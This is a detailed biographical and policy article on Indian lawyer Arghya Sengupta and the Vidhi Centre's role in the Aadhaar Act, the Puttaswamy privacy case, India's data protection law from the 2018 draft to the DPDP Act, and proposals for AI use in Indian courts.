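# Arghya Sengupta on Indian technology law, data protection and AI regulation

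## Vidhi, the Aadhaar law and the privacy case, 2013 to 2018

Arghya Sengupta is an Indian constitutional lawyer and the research director of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a New Delhi think tank that drafts laws for Indian governments. He came first in his class at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore in 2008 and went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. There he wrote a doctorate on the independence and accountability of India's senior judges and lectured in administrative law, according to *Arghya Sengupta*, a curriculum vitae on the All India Tennis Association's website. He founded Vidhi with three colleagues in 2013. Most of his books and journal articles are about judges and the Constitution. His involvement in technology law grew out of work for the state. He helped draft the statute behind India's national identity number, argued in the Supreme Court's 2017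 privacy case and sat on the committee that wrote India's first data protection bill.

### How Vidhi drafts a law

Vidhi is a non-profit whose stated aim is to help "make better laws and improve governance for the public good" (for example, in Goyal, Somayajula and colleagues, 2022, *Referencer on the Recommendations of the Joint Parliamentary Committee Report*). Much of its work is for the people who make the laws. Sengupta's CV gives a total of more than 390 assignments, and *Arghya Sengupta*, a biography from The Sedona Conference, an American legal institute, lists his clients as the central government, state governments and regulators.

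A ministry that wants to introduce or replace a law engages Vidhi to do the research and turn the policy into clauses. Vidhi's draft has no legal force. The ministry can rewrite it, other ministries comment on it, and the cabinet approves a final text. A minister then introduces the bill in Parliament, where members can amend it or send it to a committee before they vote. A regulator's rules go through fewer steps. When Vidhi helped the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) with its 2016 rules against discriminatory pricing of internet data, TRAI could issue the text itself. In both cases, the public sees the client's version, which doesn't show which words came from Vidhi.

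Donors and government clients both pay for this. The Caravan's *From Aadhaar to Aarogya Setu, Vidhi’s questionable role in technology-related policy making* (2020), the most detailed critical account of the organisation, reports that Vidhi's funders include the Mahindra Group, the Pirojsha Godrej Foundation, the Tata Trusts, the technology investor Mohandas Pai and the philanthropist Rohini Nilekani. Rohini Nilekani's husband, Nandan Nilekani, was the chief architect of Aadhaar.

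Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that ties a resident of India to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues it. The Planning Commission, a government body, set up UIDAI by executive notification, without a statute (The Leap Blog, 2020). For years, the state gathered the biometrics of hundreds of millions of people under this administrative order. A 2010 bill would have given UIDAI a statutory basis, but a parliamentary committee rejected it.

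Vidhi became involved in the second attempt. According to his CV, Sengupta assisted UIDAI in drafting what became the Aadhaar Act of 2016, in an assignment that ran from 2015 to 2019. The CV credits the Act with giving the number a statutory basis and introducing the first privacy protections for its collection and use. Section 7 also let central and state governments demand Aadhaar from anyone claiming a subsidy or benefit paid out of public funds. Section 57 did not prevent other uses, including by private companies under a contract.

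After the text passed to the government, the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, introduced it in March 2016 as a money bill, a category for taxing and spending on which the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, can only recommend changes. The Rajya Sabha recommended several, but the lower house rejected them all, and the bill became law that month.

The Caravan reported that a minister told the Rajya Sabha in March 2018 that the government had paid Vidhi about 4.8 million rupees over five years for legal services in drafting Aadhaar. The magazine also cited the business site The Ken, which described Vidhi as what many consider the Act's "shadow authors". The payment shows that Vidhi worked on the text, but not that it chose the policy or the money bill route, which became the most contested part of the Act.

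APN Live reported that Jaitley told Parliament the bill rested on the premise that privacy was a fundamental right, and that it was "too late in the day" to contest it. At the time, the government's lawyers were contesting that premise in the Supreme Court, and Sengupta did the same the following year.

### What Sengupta argued in Puttaswamy

The case began as a challenge to Aadhaar led by a retired judge, K.S. Puttaswamy. The government replied that Indians had no fundamental right to privacy for Aadhaar to violate, and cited two old rulings: *M.P. Sharma*, decided by eight judges in 1954, and *Kharak Singh*, decided by six and reported in 1963. A smaller bench cannot overrule a larger one, so the question went from a referral in August 2015 to a bench of five in July 2017, and then to a bench of nine. According to SFLC.in's *Nine-judge Constitution Bench of Supreme Court hears arguments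 on right to privacy*, the nine judges had to decide whether those two rulings still held.

Whether privacy was a fundamental right mattered because Indian courts can strike down an Act of Parliament that breaches a fundamental right in Part III of the Constitution. They cannot do so for a right that exists only at common law or in a statute, since Parliament can legislate it away. The judges pressed this point on 1 August 2017, in exchanges that SCC Online (2017) reported almost line by line. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud asked how a citizen could complain that a data protection law protected too little if privacy was not a fundamental right. Tushar Mehta, appearing for UIDAI, replied that the citizen could not challenge the law.

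Sengupta spoke the next day, last on the government side, for the State of Haryana and for TRAI. His argument was better than most of those before it. He said that the word "privacy" added nothing, because the Constitution already protected liberty. According to Bar and Bench's *Right to privacy Supreme Court reserves judgment*, he told the court that "Privacy in jurisprudence is nothing but liberty interest". He did not argue that privacy was a luxury, or that Indians cared less about it than Americans.

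Sengupta argued, roughly, that if privacy is a right to be let alone, everyone else has a duty not to interfere, and one has to ask what the person is being let alone to do. He drew here on Wesley Hohfeld, the American jurist who analysed rights by their corresponding duties. Nobody has a right to take drugs merely because they are at home. Such a case depends on whether the act is a protected liberty, and the privacy of the setting is irrelevant. He said people also have no right against being spied on in public. By his account, American courts had come to decide abortion and same-sex cases on the basis of liberty rather than privacy. He proposed that Indian judges ask in each case whether there is a liberty interest, whether it belongs under personal liberty or another freedom such as religion, and what restrictions the Constitution allows on it. The court would then not need a new general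 right.

Sengupta dealt with personal data separately. A central rule of data protection is purpose limitation, under which whoever collects data for one purpose may not use it for another. Sengupta argued that this was a matter of contract and could not be written into a constitution. He also argued that data protection was largely "horizontal", a matter between individuals and companies, where fundamental rights mostly do not apply, and he urged the court to stay out of such a complex field. The Caravan quotes him as calling any right to privacy "conceptually unsound" and saying that only comprehensive legislation could deal with the concerns behind it.

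Justice Rohinton Nariman congratulated Sengupta and Gopal Sankaranarayanan, who had argued for a think tank on the same side. The Quint's *Supreme Court reserves judgment right to privacy fundamental right* (2017) also singled out both as more nuanced than the lawyers who had warned that Aadhaar would collapse. Some of the judges had already shown that they were open to Sengupta's argument. Earlier in the hearings, Chandrachud had called privacy a smaller subset of liberty, and the Chief Justice had agreed. Minutes after Sengupta sat down, Chandrachud put nearly the same question to the other side, asking what privacy adds if it is only a part of liberty.

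Arvind Datar, for the petitioners, replied that if privacy is part of a fundamental right, it is a fundamental right, and that if it isn't, a person has no remedy when a statute takes it away. Alok Prasanna Kumar, a co-founder of Vidhi, was covering the hearings as a journalist and disclosed that Sengupta was his colleague. Kumar (2017), in *Aadhaar SC hearing ends*, credited Sengupta's argument with bringing nuance but doubted that privacy could be divided into protected and unprotected parts. He thought the real dispute was whether the state could compel people to hand over information with no constitutional limit on its use, and he questioned whether losing control of that information would leave a person's freedom to choose unaffected.

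Sengupta's case is weakest on databases. The liberty analysis works well for decisions about the body or the family, where the state stops someone from doing something. But when the government pools a person's records, it gains power over that person, even though it may not have stopped them from doing anything. Sengupta's answer was to leave this problem to contract and legislation, and so to the body whose power the petitioners wanted to limit.

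### What the court decided

On 24 August 2017 all nine judges held that the Constitution protects a right to privacy. The judgment runs to 547 pages (Tomlinson 2017, *Case Law, India*). It has six opinions, one by Chandrachud for himself and three other judges, and a concurrence from each of the remaining five (Bhandari 2017, *An Analysis of Puttaswamy*). The court overruled *M.P. Sharma* and *Kharak Singh* so far as they denied the right.

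The judges came quite close to Sengupta's premise but drew the opposite conclusion from it. They found privacy within Article 21's guarantee of life and personal liberty and within the other freedoms of Part III, and did not create a separate article for it. The lead opinion reasoned that once privacy is an incident of those liberties, an objection that it is only a common law right "misses the wood for the trees". It rejected leaving the matter to Parliament because the legislature can modify or annul a statutory right by a simple enactment, the same point Datar had made about remedies. Both passages, which the blog post *Right to privacy Supreme Court judgement* (2017) reproduces, answered the central government's version of the argument, but the second also defeats Sengupta's.

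He had more success on data protection. The right the court recognised is not absolute, and the state may intrude on it if it has a law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. The lead opinion left the design of a data protection regime to the government and noted that the government had just appointed an expert committee.

### The tax case and the 2018 ruling

Sengupta had already defended Aadhaar in court that spring. In *Binoy Viswam v. Union of India*, the petitioners challenged a new section of the Income Tax Act that required people to quote an Aadhaar number when filing a return or applying for a PAN, the number that identifies a taxpayer. According to his CV, he appeared for the Union of India, but Vidhi told The Caravan that he appeared for UIDAI. The practical difference is small because both were defending the same section. On 9 June 2017, two judges upheld the section,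 rejecting claims of inequality and interference with trade. They left the privacy objection to the larger bench and, until it was settled, protected people without an Aadhaar number from losing their PAN.

On 26 September 2018, five judges upheld most of the Act by four to one. The majority kept section 7, which lets the state make welfare depend on Aadhaar, and the link to tax records that Sengupta had defended. They struck down the part of section 57 that let private companies demand the number under a contract, and ended compulsory linking to bank accounts and mobile phones. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act because Parliament had passed it as a money bill.

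Recognising the right to privacy changed little for welfare claimants. The majority weighed claimants' privacy against their own dignity in receiving food and benefits, and found for the scheme. Law and Other Things' *Preserving Privacy After Puttaswamy II* objects that this reasoning sets the individual against the community, so that the individual will always lose to whatever the state presents as the community's interest. The right did more for bank customers, but not for long. In January 2019 the government put forward an amending bill to allow "voluntary" use of Aadhaar for bank accounts and SIM cards.

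### Drafter, advocate and adviser

The most persistent criticism of Vidhi is about its combination of roles. Vidhi helped write the Aadhaar Act. Its research director defended Aadhaar in court and argued against a separate right to privacy, then helped design the law meant to protect people's data, including from Aadhaar.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) created an expert committee on data protection on 31 July 2017. It is known as the Srikrishna Committee after its chairman, the retired Supreme Court judge B.N. Srikrishna. The members listed in the order (MeitY, 2017) include Sengupta, the chief executive of UIDAI, the telecom secretary, the national cyber security coordinator, the head of an industry body for data security, and several academics and officials, but nobody from a civil liberties group.

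On 5 November, twenty-two people, including A.P. Shah, a former chief justice of the Delhi High Court, and the lawyers Indira Jaising and Prashant Bhushan, wrote to Srikrishna to object to the composition of his committee. They wrote that most members had voiced views that seemed to support Aadhaar, and that some had "taken stands in the Supreme Court to challenge the fundamental right to privacy". *Legal Stalwarts & Activists Question Composition Of Data Privacy Panel* (Mandhani, 2017) reproduces the letter in full. The letter did not name Sengupta, but the description fits him. The signatories asked Srikrishna to use his power to co-opt members and to publish the committee's papers. An earlier privacy committee under Shah had set a precedent by drawing on civil society in 2012.

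It did not work. LiveLaw's *Justice Srikrishna Committee 150 citizens write to Law Min RS Prasad* reported that more than 150 people later wrote to the minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, with the same concerns. According to DNA's *Data protection*, they said they were disappointed that Srikrishna had co-opted no one. One of the original signatories also said that officials had refused to release the committee's minutes under the Right to Information Act, according to Global Voices' *In India, regulators are deciding the fate of sensitive data* (2018). Sanjay Hegde, a senior Supreme Court advocate, was more direct about Sengupta, telling the Economic Times that he saw "credibility issues" in someone arguing for Aadhaar in court while sitting on the panel drafting the data protection bill.

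The Caravan reported in 2020 that Vidhi had given Prasad a presentation on 19 May 2017, before the judgment in *Binoy Viswam*, proposing a data protection law and a "high-level multi-stakeholder committee" to guide it. According to its chronology, MeitY proposed such a committee the next month, with Sengupta on it. The ministry later told Parliament that it had also hired Vidhi to staff the committee, at a rate of 880,000 rupees.

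Vidhi called the insinuations of a conflict of interest "baseless". It replied that Sengupta had represented UIDAI in April and May 2017 and the judgment came on 9 June, but the committee did not exist until 31 July. The committee's work was also much wider than Aadhaar, covering data held by individuals, companies and governments.

The second point is fair. The first is accurate about *Binoy Viswam* but leaves out the presentation in May and Puttaswamy. MeitY named Sengupta to the committee on 31 July. Mehta told the nine judges about the new committee on 1 August, as a sign that legislation was on its way, and Sengupta addressed them on 2 August. SCL's *India* asked at the time whether the government had appointed the committee to support the argument that a statute would be enough. If so, Sengupta's own appointment was a small part of the evidence for the argument he was making.

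None of this shows that he acted in bad faith. Advocates argue for clients, and he told the court that data needed a detailed statute, which is consistent with agreeing to help write one. But the critics' complaint did not depend on bad faith. They wanted the panel to include some members who had started from the other side, and Vidhi's reply does not address that.

The Caravan also found that Vidhi's company filings showed about 2.1 million rupees due from the home ministry for 2017–18, and 90,000 rupees the year after from NATGRID, a project that links databases for intelligence and police use. Neither Vidhi nor the ministry had publicised the work, and two former employees told the magazine that not everyone inside Vidhi knew of the NATGRID project. Vidhi was advising on privacy law and had a client that the law might restrain, which appears to be a real conflict of interest. The committee's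 output gives little sign that this softened the result. Its 2018 report named NATGRID among the agencies operating without a statute and called this "potentially unconstitutional".

An anonymous privacy activist made a broader objection in the same article, arguing that in Indian technology policy, private groups first build a system with the government and lawyers then write a law "to cover and fix the vulnerabilities of the code". Aadhaar fits this description reasonably well, because enrolment ran for years before there was an Act. Aarogya Setu, the contact-tracing app the government released in April 2020, partly fits it too, and Sengupta appears on the app's official list of contributors. Vidhi did not create this order of events for Aadhaar, and the late statute gave people protections that an executive notification had not. But the drafters of a late statute have to work around a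 system that already has hundreds of millions of people in it, and by then they are unlikely to be asked whether it should exist at all.

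## The data protection law from first draft to statute, 2017 to 2026

Sengupta had argued in the Supreme Court that only a detailed statute could protect personal data, and he then helped draft one on the Srikrishna Committee. On 27 July 2018 the committee sent MeitY a 213-page report and a draft bill of 112 sections. The government introduced its own version in 2019 and withdrew it in 2022. In August 2023 Parliament passed the DPDP Act, which has 44 sections. Between the committee's draft and the Act, the limits on the government's own use of data became much weaker.

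### The 2018 design

The committee started from the premise that people depend on the companies that hold their data. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, the committee wanted to balance a person's interest in their data against the service provider's interests, and concluded that the relationship between person and provider was fiduciary. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is someone on whom another person relies and who owes that person special care. Indian law therefore calls whoever decides why and how to process personal data a "data fiduciary", and the person the data is about a "data principal".

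In *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018*, this became a duty to process data fairly and reasonably, in a way that respects the person's privacy. That is less than a trustee owes, since a company could still make money from the data. The next section made purpose limitation a statutory duty for government departments as well as companies. Sengupta had told the Supreme Court that purpose limitation was a matter of contract.

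Consent was the main ground for processing. It had to be free, informed, specific, clear and capable of being withdrawn. But someone who withdrew consent that a contract depended on had to bear the legal consequences. A borrower who stopped a lender from processing her repayment records, for example, might be in breach of the loan. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary objected to this rule in HuffPost India's *Srikrishna Report* (2018).

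Sections 13 to 17 of the bill allowed processing without consent for state functions, compliance with the law, emergencies, employment and other "reasonable purposes". The provision for state functions was the most contested. Sunil Abraham of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group, pointed out in The Economic Times (2018) that the bill let the state process data for any function of Parliament or a state legislature, even one that no law authorised. The provision was narrower for government departments, which could skip consent to provide a benefit or service, or to issue a licence or certificate, if a law authorised the function. A welfare office therefore didn't need an applicant's consent, but it still had to follow the bill's other rules.

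A new Data Protection Authority would write regulations, investigate breaches and impose fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Within days, Sengupta (2018) defended the bill in *A free & fair digital economy*, a Times of India column of 30 July, as asserting India's sovereignty and safeguarding its citizens' interests. Critics doubted that it protected citizens from the state. In ThePrint's *Draft data protection bill pays little attention to the dangers of state*, Madhav Khosla and Ananth Padmanabhan argued that the committee had recognised the danger from private companies but seemed to have forgotten the danger from government. Two other lawyers, Apar Gupta and Ujwala Uppaluri, accused the committee of undermining the Puttaswamy judgment. Narayanan, a colleague of Sengupta's at Vidhi who had assisted the committee, denied the charge in *Our privacy’s worth* and called the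 report and bill imperfect but "honest attempts to provide rational solutions to real problems".

The committee did show some independence on Aadhaar, even though UIDAI's chief executive and its former advocate were members. It recommended making UIDAI autonomous from the government bodies that use Aadhaar and giving it a regulator's enforcement powers. ThePrint's *Data protection panel ‘may have’ been a divided house, decision is collective* reports that one member, the business school director Rishikesha Krishnan, complained that this was outside the committee's remit.

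### A security agency asks for customer records

The three texts differ most on the state's exemptions, the regulator and transfers abroad.

| | 2018 draft | 2019 bill | DPDP Act, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State security | Section 42: an Act of Parliament must authorise the processing | Clause 35: the government can exempt an agency by written order | Section 17: the government can exempt an agency by notification |
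| Who selects the regulator | Section 50: a senior judge, the cabinet secretary and an expert | Clause 42: three senior civil servants | Section 19: the central government |
| Data going abroad | Sections 40–41: a copy of all personal data stays in India | Clauses 33–34: a copy of sensitive data stays in India | Section 16: data can go anywhere the government has not restricted |

Suppose an intelligence agency asks a ride-hailing company for the names, phone numbers and journeys of 50,000 customers who travelled near a protest.

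Under the 2018 draft, the agency would have needed a law made by Parliament. It would have had to follow the procedure in that law and use the records only in ways that were necessary and proportionate. The Northlines' *Exemptions to Govt agencies in draft data Bill warranted?* traces these conditions to Puttaswamy. An agency without its own statute would have struggled to meet the first condition. It might have relied on the interception powers in the Information Technology Act, but it would still have had to justify taking all 50,000 records, handle them fairly and keep them secure.

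In its report, the committee called for a law on intelligence gathering with "parliamentary oversight as well as judicial pre-approval" of requests for data without consent, according to a draft quoted by The Caravan. Its bill did not include the judicial approval, so no judge would have had to see an agency's request before a company complied.

In December 2018 the home ministry authorised ten agencies to intercept, monitor and decrypt information on any computer. Akriti Gaur, another of Sengupta's colleagues, said in IAPP's *India's actions deviate from the Justice Srikrishna Committee Report* that the authorisation departed from the committee's position that a data protection law should not give blanket exceptions for surveillance.

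Under clause 35 of the 2019 bill, the agency would no longer have needed a statute. The central government could exempt it from any or all of the law if it thought this "necessary or expedient" for state security, public order or a few other purposes. The government had to record its reasons in writing, and later rules would set the safeguards. In *An Annotated Version of the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019*, Sinha, Hickok and colleagues (2020) objected that an executive notification cannot take away a fundamental right. The ride-hailing customers would probably never have learned of the order or been able to contest it.

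Srikrishna was furious. In *‘They’ll Take Data, Won’t Ask’*, an interview with Mishra for Outlook magazine, he said that the government had removed his committee's safeguards and that the result would "lead to an Orwellian state". His committee had held public meetings in every major city, but officials then settled the final text in private, and he asked why they had wasted his time.

A joint parliamentary committee reviewed the bill for two years. In December 2021 it proposed that any procedure for exempted agencies be "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate". Seven dissent notes accompanied its report, most of them about clause 35. The Hindu's *Nation’s interest always trumps individual’s interest, says JPC chief* reported that the committee's chairman, P.P. Chaudhary, called the dissents on the clause misconceived and politically motivated, and argued that revealing the reasons for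 an exemption would endanger the state. His argument doesn't really answer the critics, because the 2018 draft had required Parliament to pass a law setting out when an agency could seek anyone's records, without requiring the agency to publish its reasons.

By this time Sengupta had put his name to much the same criticism. In a January 2022 document for Vidhi, Goyal and colleagues reviewed all 93 of the joint committee's recommendations, and Sengupta is the last of the six listed authors. The document gives Vidhi's collective view, so it is weaker evidence of his own opinions than a column would be. Goyal and colleagues wrote that the 2019 bill gave exempted agencies "carte blanche" and that the joint committee's wording improved on this but left out duties such as fair processing and data security. They recommended going back to the Srikrishna draft, as the opposition MP Jairam Ramesh had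 proposed in his dissent. They also opposed a change that would have let the head of a government department pass responsibility for an offence to a subordinate after an internal inquiry.

The DPDP Act did the opposite. Once the central government notifies an agency under section 17, the Act does not apply to any of the agency's processing. The section doesn't require written reasons or special safeguards, and the exemption also covers any data the agency passes on to the central government. In the example, the ride-hailing company would still have to comply with the Act. But section 36 lets the government demand information from companies, and the 2025 rules let it forbid them to disclose the demand if disclosure could harm national security. A customer who found out could still go to court and rely on the Constitution, which no statute can override, but it would be hard to find out.

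In July 2023, Srikrishna said the draft "gives too much margin to the government", according to IAPP's *Retired justice calls out DPDPB government exemption* (2023). Alok Prasanna Kumar, the Vidhi co-founder who had covered the Puttaswamy hearings, wrote in Global Voices that the power to exempt was not restrained "either procedurally or substantively".

### From an authority to a board

The 2018 draft protected the regulator mainly through the way its members were chosen. The Chief Justice of India, or another Supreme Court judge, would chair the selection panel and nominate its expert. In the 2019 bill, all three panel members were government secretaries. Srikrishna told Outlook that his committee had wanted civil society leaders on the authority and that government nominees would now dominate it. His committee's 2018 draft had reserved no seats for civil society, but it had kept the government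 from choosing the members alone.

The joint committee wanted to add technical, legal and academic experts to the panel, and Goyal and colleagues agreed. The committee also wanted the government's directions to bind the authority on every matter, not only on policy. Goyal and colleagues rejected this because the authority would have to regulate many government bodies and so needed to stay at "arm's length" from the government. They pointed out that the laws on India's telecom, competition and securities regulators limit such directions to policy.

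The dispute ended when the government dropped the authority. It withdrew the bill on 3 August 2022, citing the joint committee's long list of amendments, according to DLA Piper's *India government withdraws long awaited personal data protection bill* (2022). Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *A Setback for Data Privacy Rights* called the withdrawal a loss for citizens and an admission of defeat in the government's attempt to control big American technology companies. The next draft, published that November, replaced the authority with a Data Protection Board that hears cases and imposes penalties but cannot write regulations.

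There was a serious case for a narrower body, because an authority with power to write rules for almost every business in India could do a lot of damage if it did the job badly. Burman (2022), in *Resisting the Leviathan*, welcomed the change and thought the new draft struck a better balance between privacy and the economic use of data. But someone still has to write the rules, and under the DPDP Act that is the central government, which also appoints the board's members for two-year terms.

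The board can fine a company up to 2.5 billion rupees for failing to secure personal data, so Kumar's description of it as "toothless" is too strong. But if the ride-hailing company leaked its customers' journeys, the board couldn't award those customers compensation, which both earlier bills had provided for.

### Keeping data in India

Data localisation is the part of the 2018 bill that best fits Sengupta's phrase about sovereignty. Section 40 required every data fiduciary to keep, on a server in India, at least one copy of the personal data it handled. The government could also designate some data as "critical", which companies could process only in India. The Caravan's *Data Localisation and the RTI Act* (2018) reported that the committee had changed its position late and that the final text was nearly the opposite of an earlier draft the magazine had obtained.

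The committee gave four main reasons for requiring copies of data to be stored in India. Indian police often had to wait a long time for evidence held by foreign companies. India depended on undersea cables that could fail. Local data would help build an Indian AI industry, and storing it there would make foreign surveillance harder. The first reason is probably the strongest, though it should worry anyone who thought the limits on the state were too weak. The last is hard to reconcile with a rule that required only a local copy, because another copy could still go abroad.

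Two members dissented. Krishnan wrote that the localisation duty went against "the basic philosophy of the internet" and imposed costs without a proportional benefit to data protection. Rama Vedashree, who headed a data security body set up by India's software industry association, called the restrictions regressive and a possible trade barrier. She also objected to classifying passwords and financial data as sensitive. Srikrishna replied that the panel had taken a middle path and that China and Russia made localisation absolute, according to Business Standard. He attributed much of the opposition to lobbying, which was certainly intense, but Krishnan ran a business school and had no obvious commercial interest in the outcome.

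*Lost in the Data Localization Debate* (Burman, 2019) noted reports from October 2019 that the government wanted to soften the rule. The bill it introduced that December applied the copying duty only to sensitive data, such as health and financial records. Other personal data could leave India freely. In our example, the company could have kept records of its customers' journeys only in Singapore, but would have needed a copy of their payment details in India.

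The joint committee moved back towards government control of data transfers. It wanted the regulator to consult the government before approving any contract for sending sensitive data abroad, and to refuse contracts that went against "State policy". Goyal and colleagues rejected both ideas, arguing that ministers should not vet private contracts one by one and that the meaning of "State policy" was unclear. They suggested sorting countries into red, yellow and green groups according to their data protection laws. They were less hostile to localisation itself and supported a comprehensive government policy on it. They were not quite consistent, since they accepted consultation with the government when the regulator allowed other transfers of sensitive data.

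The DPDP Act contains no general duty to keep a copy of personal data in India. Companies can send such data to any country unless the government restricts transfers to it, and the Act sets no test for choosing which countries to restrict. Stricter rules outside the Act still apply, such as the central bank's requirement that payment companies store transaction data in India. The 2025 rules bring back some localisation, but at the government's discretion rather than as the statutory duty first proposed. On a committee's advice, the government can specify data that the largest or riskiest data fiduciaries must keep in the country.

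### Making companies share data

In September 2019 MeitY set up another committee to consider non-personal data, such as traffic counts or anonymised sales records. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a former head of the software company Infosys, chaired it. In its draft report of July 2020, the committee proposed that companies share such data with other companies, public bodies and communities.

Under this plan, a start-up could ask a company for a dataset. If the company refused, a new regulator would weigh the social, public or economic benefits of sharing it. Anyone could also see metadata describing what companies and the government held. PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* gives the example of a start-up that combines carmakers' road information with traffic data to find the safest routes. IT for Change's *Treating Data as Commons* supported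 the plan by comparing data to roads and electricity, which the public often owned or closely regulated in the industrial age. But the public usually paid for the roads, while companies collect the data themselves and have less reason to do so if they expect to hand it over. A revised report in December 2020 dropped sharing for purely commercial purposes and concentrated on public-interest uses.

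The joint committee then tried to bring non-personal data into the data protection bill because it thought nobody could reliably separate the two kinds of data. Goyal and colleagues disagreed. They argued that most non-personal data, such as weather readings, was never about anyone, and that properly anonymised data cannot identify anyone either. The 2019 bill already made it a crime to re-identify people from anonymised data. They said that putting both kinds of data into one privacy law would be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". They proposed a separate law for non-personal data under the same regulator, much as India's central bank administers separate laws on banking and foreign exchange.

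Their argument works for weather data but is less convincing for data like the ride-hailing company's journeys with the names removed, because a regular trip from a house to an office can identify the passenger. They acknowledged this risk and thought stronger penalties could deal with it. They took no firm position on whether companies should have to share data at all, and considered it too early to regulate while the government's own policy was unclear.

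When the government withdrew the bill in 2022, it promised a broader legal framework that would cover non-personal data, as Nachiappan (2022) noted in *India's Quest for a Data Protection Framework*. But the DPDP Act covers only digital personal data, and the duty to share non-personal data never became law. The Act kept the two kinds of data separate, as Vidhi's team wanted, but no second statute for non-personal data followed.

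### Where the law stands in December 2026

After five years of drafts, the DPDP Act passed both houses and received the president's assent in just over a week, according to Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained* (2023). Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India’s Data Protection Regime* (2025) explains that the government published the Act's rules more than two years later, in November 2025, and is bringing the law into force in stages, the first of which began on 13 November.

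That first stage covered the definitions, the provisions setting up the board and the government's power to make rules. It also included an amendment to the Right to Information Act that makes it easier for officials to withhold personal information. The amendment took effect about 18 months before citizens were due to gain any rights over their data. The 2018 draft would have required officials to weigh harm to the person against the public interest, a test Srikrishna had defended as a compromise between two fundamental rights. The DPDP Act removed the balancing test from the exemption for personal information, although a general public interest override survives elsewhere in the Right to Information Act.

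The second stage, scheduled for November 2026, covers consent managers, which are registered companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent. Almost everything else is due to take effect in May 2027. That includes the duties to give notice, obtain consent, secure data and report breaches, as well as people's rights to correct and erase their data, the rules on children and transfers abroad, and the state's exemptions. Until then, companies remain subject to the older and much thinner data security rules made under the Information Technology Act.

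Chaudhary (2026), writing on 1 August in *India's Data Protection Board*, described the board as established in law but "absent in fact", even though courts were already referring litigants to it.

Navadia (2026) objects that no test of necessity limits the state's exemptions under the Act, a complaint Srikrishna and Vidhi's team also made about earlier versions. In November, lawyers quoted in Business Standard's *DPDP Act lacks clear safeguards for investigative journalism* (2026) warned that reporters have no clear exemption. The 2018 and 2019 bills both had one. Unless the government amends the Act or grants an exemption before May 2027, a reporter investigating a minister's finances may need the minister's consent to process the records.

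## Vidhi's research on AI in courts and policing, 2020 to 2026

In his CV, Sengupta counts more than 300 publications and names five, including *Responsible AI for the Indian Justice System*, a strategy paper from April 2021. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy lists his co-authors as his colleagues Ameen Jauhar and Vaidehi Misra and the computer scientists Partha Chakrabarti, Saptarishi Ghosh and Kripabandhu Ghosh. Vidhi's later papers on facial recognition name only his colleagues as authors, so they are not evidence of Sengupta's own views.

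The Chief Justice of India, S.A. Bobde, released the strategy paper, and Srikrishna spoke at the launch, according to *Launch of strategy paper on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* by TCG CREST, the research institute that helped produce the paper. The Supreme Court had already launched SUVAS, a program that translates judgments, in November 2019 and was piloting SUPACE, which summarises case files for judges.

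### Which court work to give to AI

The paper proposed that courts start by using AI for administration, with tools to schedule hearings, draw up the daily list of cases, screen electronic filings, flag urgent cases and help sort evidence. Courts would then use what they learned from these tools to build a second generation that helps judges reach decisions, according to *Responsible AI for the Indian Justice System*, Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's summary of the paper.

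One candidate for AI tools was compensation for road accidents, where the tribunal rarely has to interpret the law. ThePrint's *Using AI tools in judicial process can improve justice delivery* quotes a passage in which a tool would list the documents a claim needs and extract the facts. The judge would then decide whether compensation is due, who must pay it and how much.

This sequence is sensible, but administrative tools can do harm too. A program that ranks cases by urgency can affect how long someone waits in jail for a bail hearing. A good record at scheduling would be weak evidence that a program could set fair compensation for a broken leg.

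The authors named three immediate risks. It might be impossible to explain how a program reached its result. A program trained on past cases might repeat their biases, or add those of its developers. Judges might stop thinking for themselves, which is probably the most serious worry in courts as overloaded as India's. They cited research showing that people tend to use computer systems to save effort rather than to make better decisions, and warned that such tools "might not improve adjudication, but rather make it worse". In the longer term, they feared that the law would stop developing and that courts would become a weaker check on the government and Parliament.

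Their main safeguard was a charter to protect due process and constitutional rights, and they supplied a draft. They also recommended wide consultation, a larger AI committee at the Supreme Court and evaluations of each tool's effects. Courts would have to publish non-sensitive data in machine-readable form for developers to use. Vidhi had raised the data problem a year earlier, in an April 2020 post on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that described judicial data as scattered and haphazard, and AI in the judiciary as a distant dream without an open data policy.

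Sengupta could also influence the courts more directly. According to his CV, he sat on the sub-committee that drew up the vision for the third phase of e-Courts, the national programme to digitise the courts. The government approved that phase in 2023. According to a survey of AI in Indian justice by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, its plans for AI include scheduling, filing, translation and legal research. These uses are close to those listed in the strategy paper, but the Supreme Court was already building some of the tools, and the CV doesn't specify what Sengupta contributed.

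### AI in Indian courts by 2026

By March 2026, India's courts had a backlog of more than 50 million cases and were using AI for much of the administrative work the strategy paper had proposed. The Blavatnik School reports that SUVAS had translated more than 31,000 Supreme Court judgments into 16 languages, each with a disclaimer that the court is not responsible for mistakes. Adalat AI, a non-profit's transcription tool, was running in over 4,000 courts across nine states. Some of these courts reported that it had shortened cases by 30 to 50%, though transcription is only one of many things that delay a case.

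The Supreme Court and 16 of the 25 High Courts were using Nyaay AI, a commercial product. Its founder says its functions include transcription, checking filings for defects and "bench allocation", which means assigning cases to judges. Assigning cases counts as administration, although the choice of judge can affect the outcome.

In July 2025 the Kerala High Court became the first High Court to adopt a policy on AI, which covers the district courts it supervises. Judges and staff there may use only tools approved by the High Court or the Supreme Court, must check the results, and may not substitute AI for legal reasoning. Violations can lead to disciplinary action. The policy addresses the danger that Sengupta and his co-authors described fairly directly, but a High Court will find it hard to detect a judge who reads an AI summary without opening the case file.

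Elsewhere, judges and staff often used AI without any such policy. The UN Development Programme's *AI For Justice* (2026), a report on India's courts, described much of this as experimental or "shadow" use. According to Chambers and Partners, one trial court relied on precedents that an AI tool had made up.

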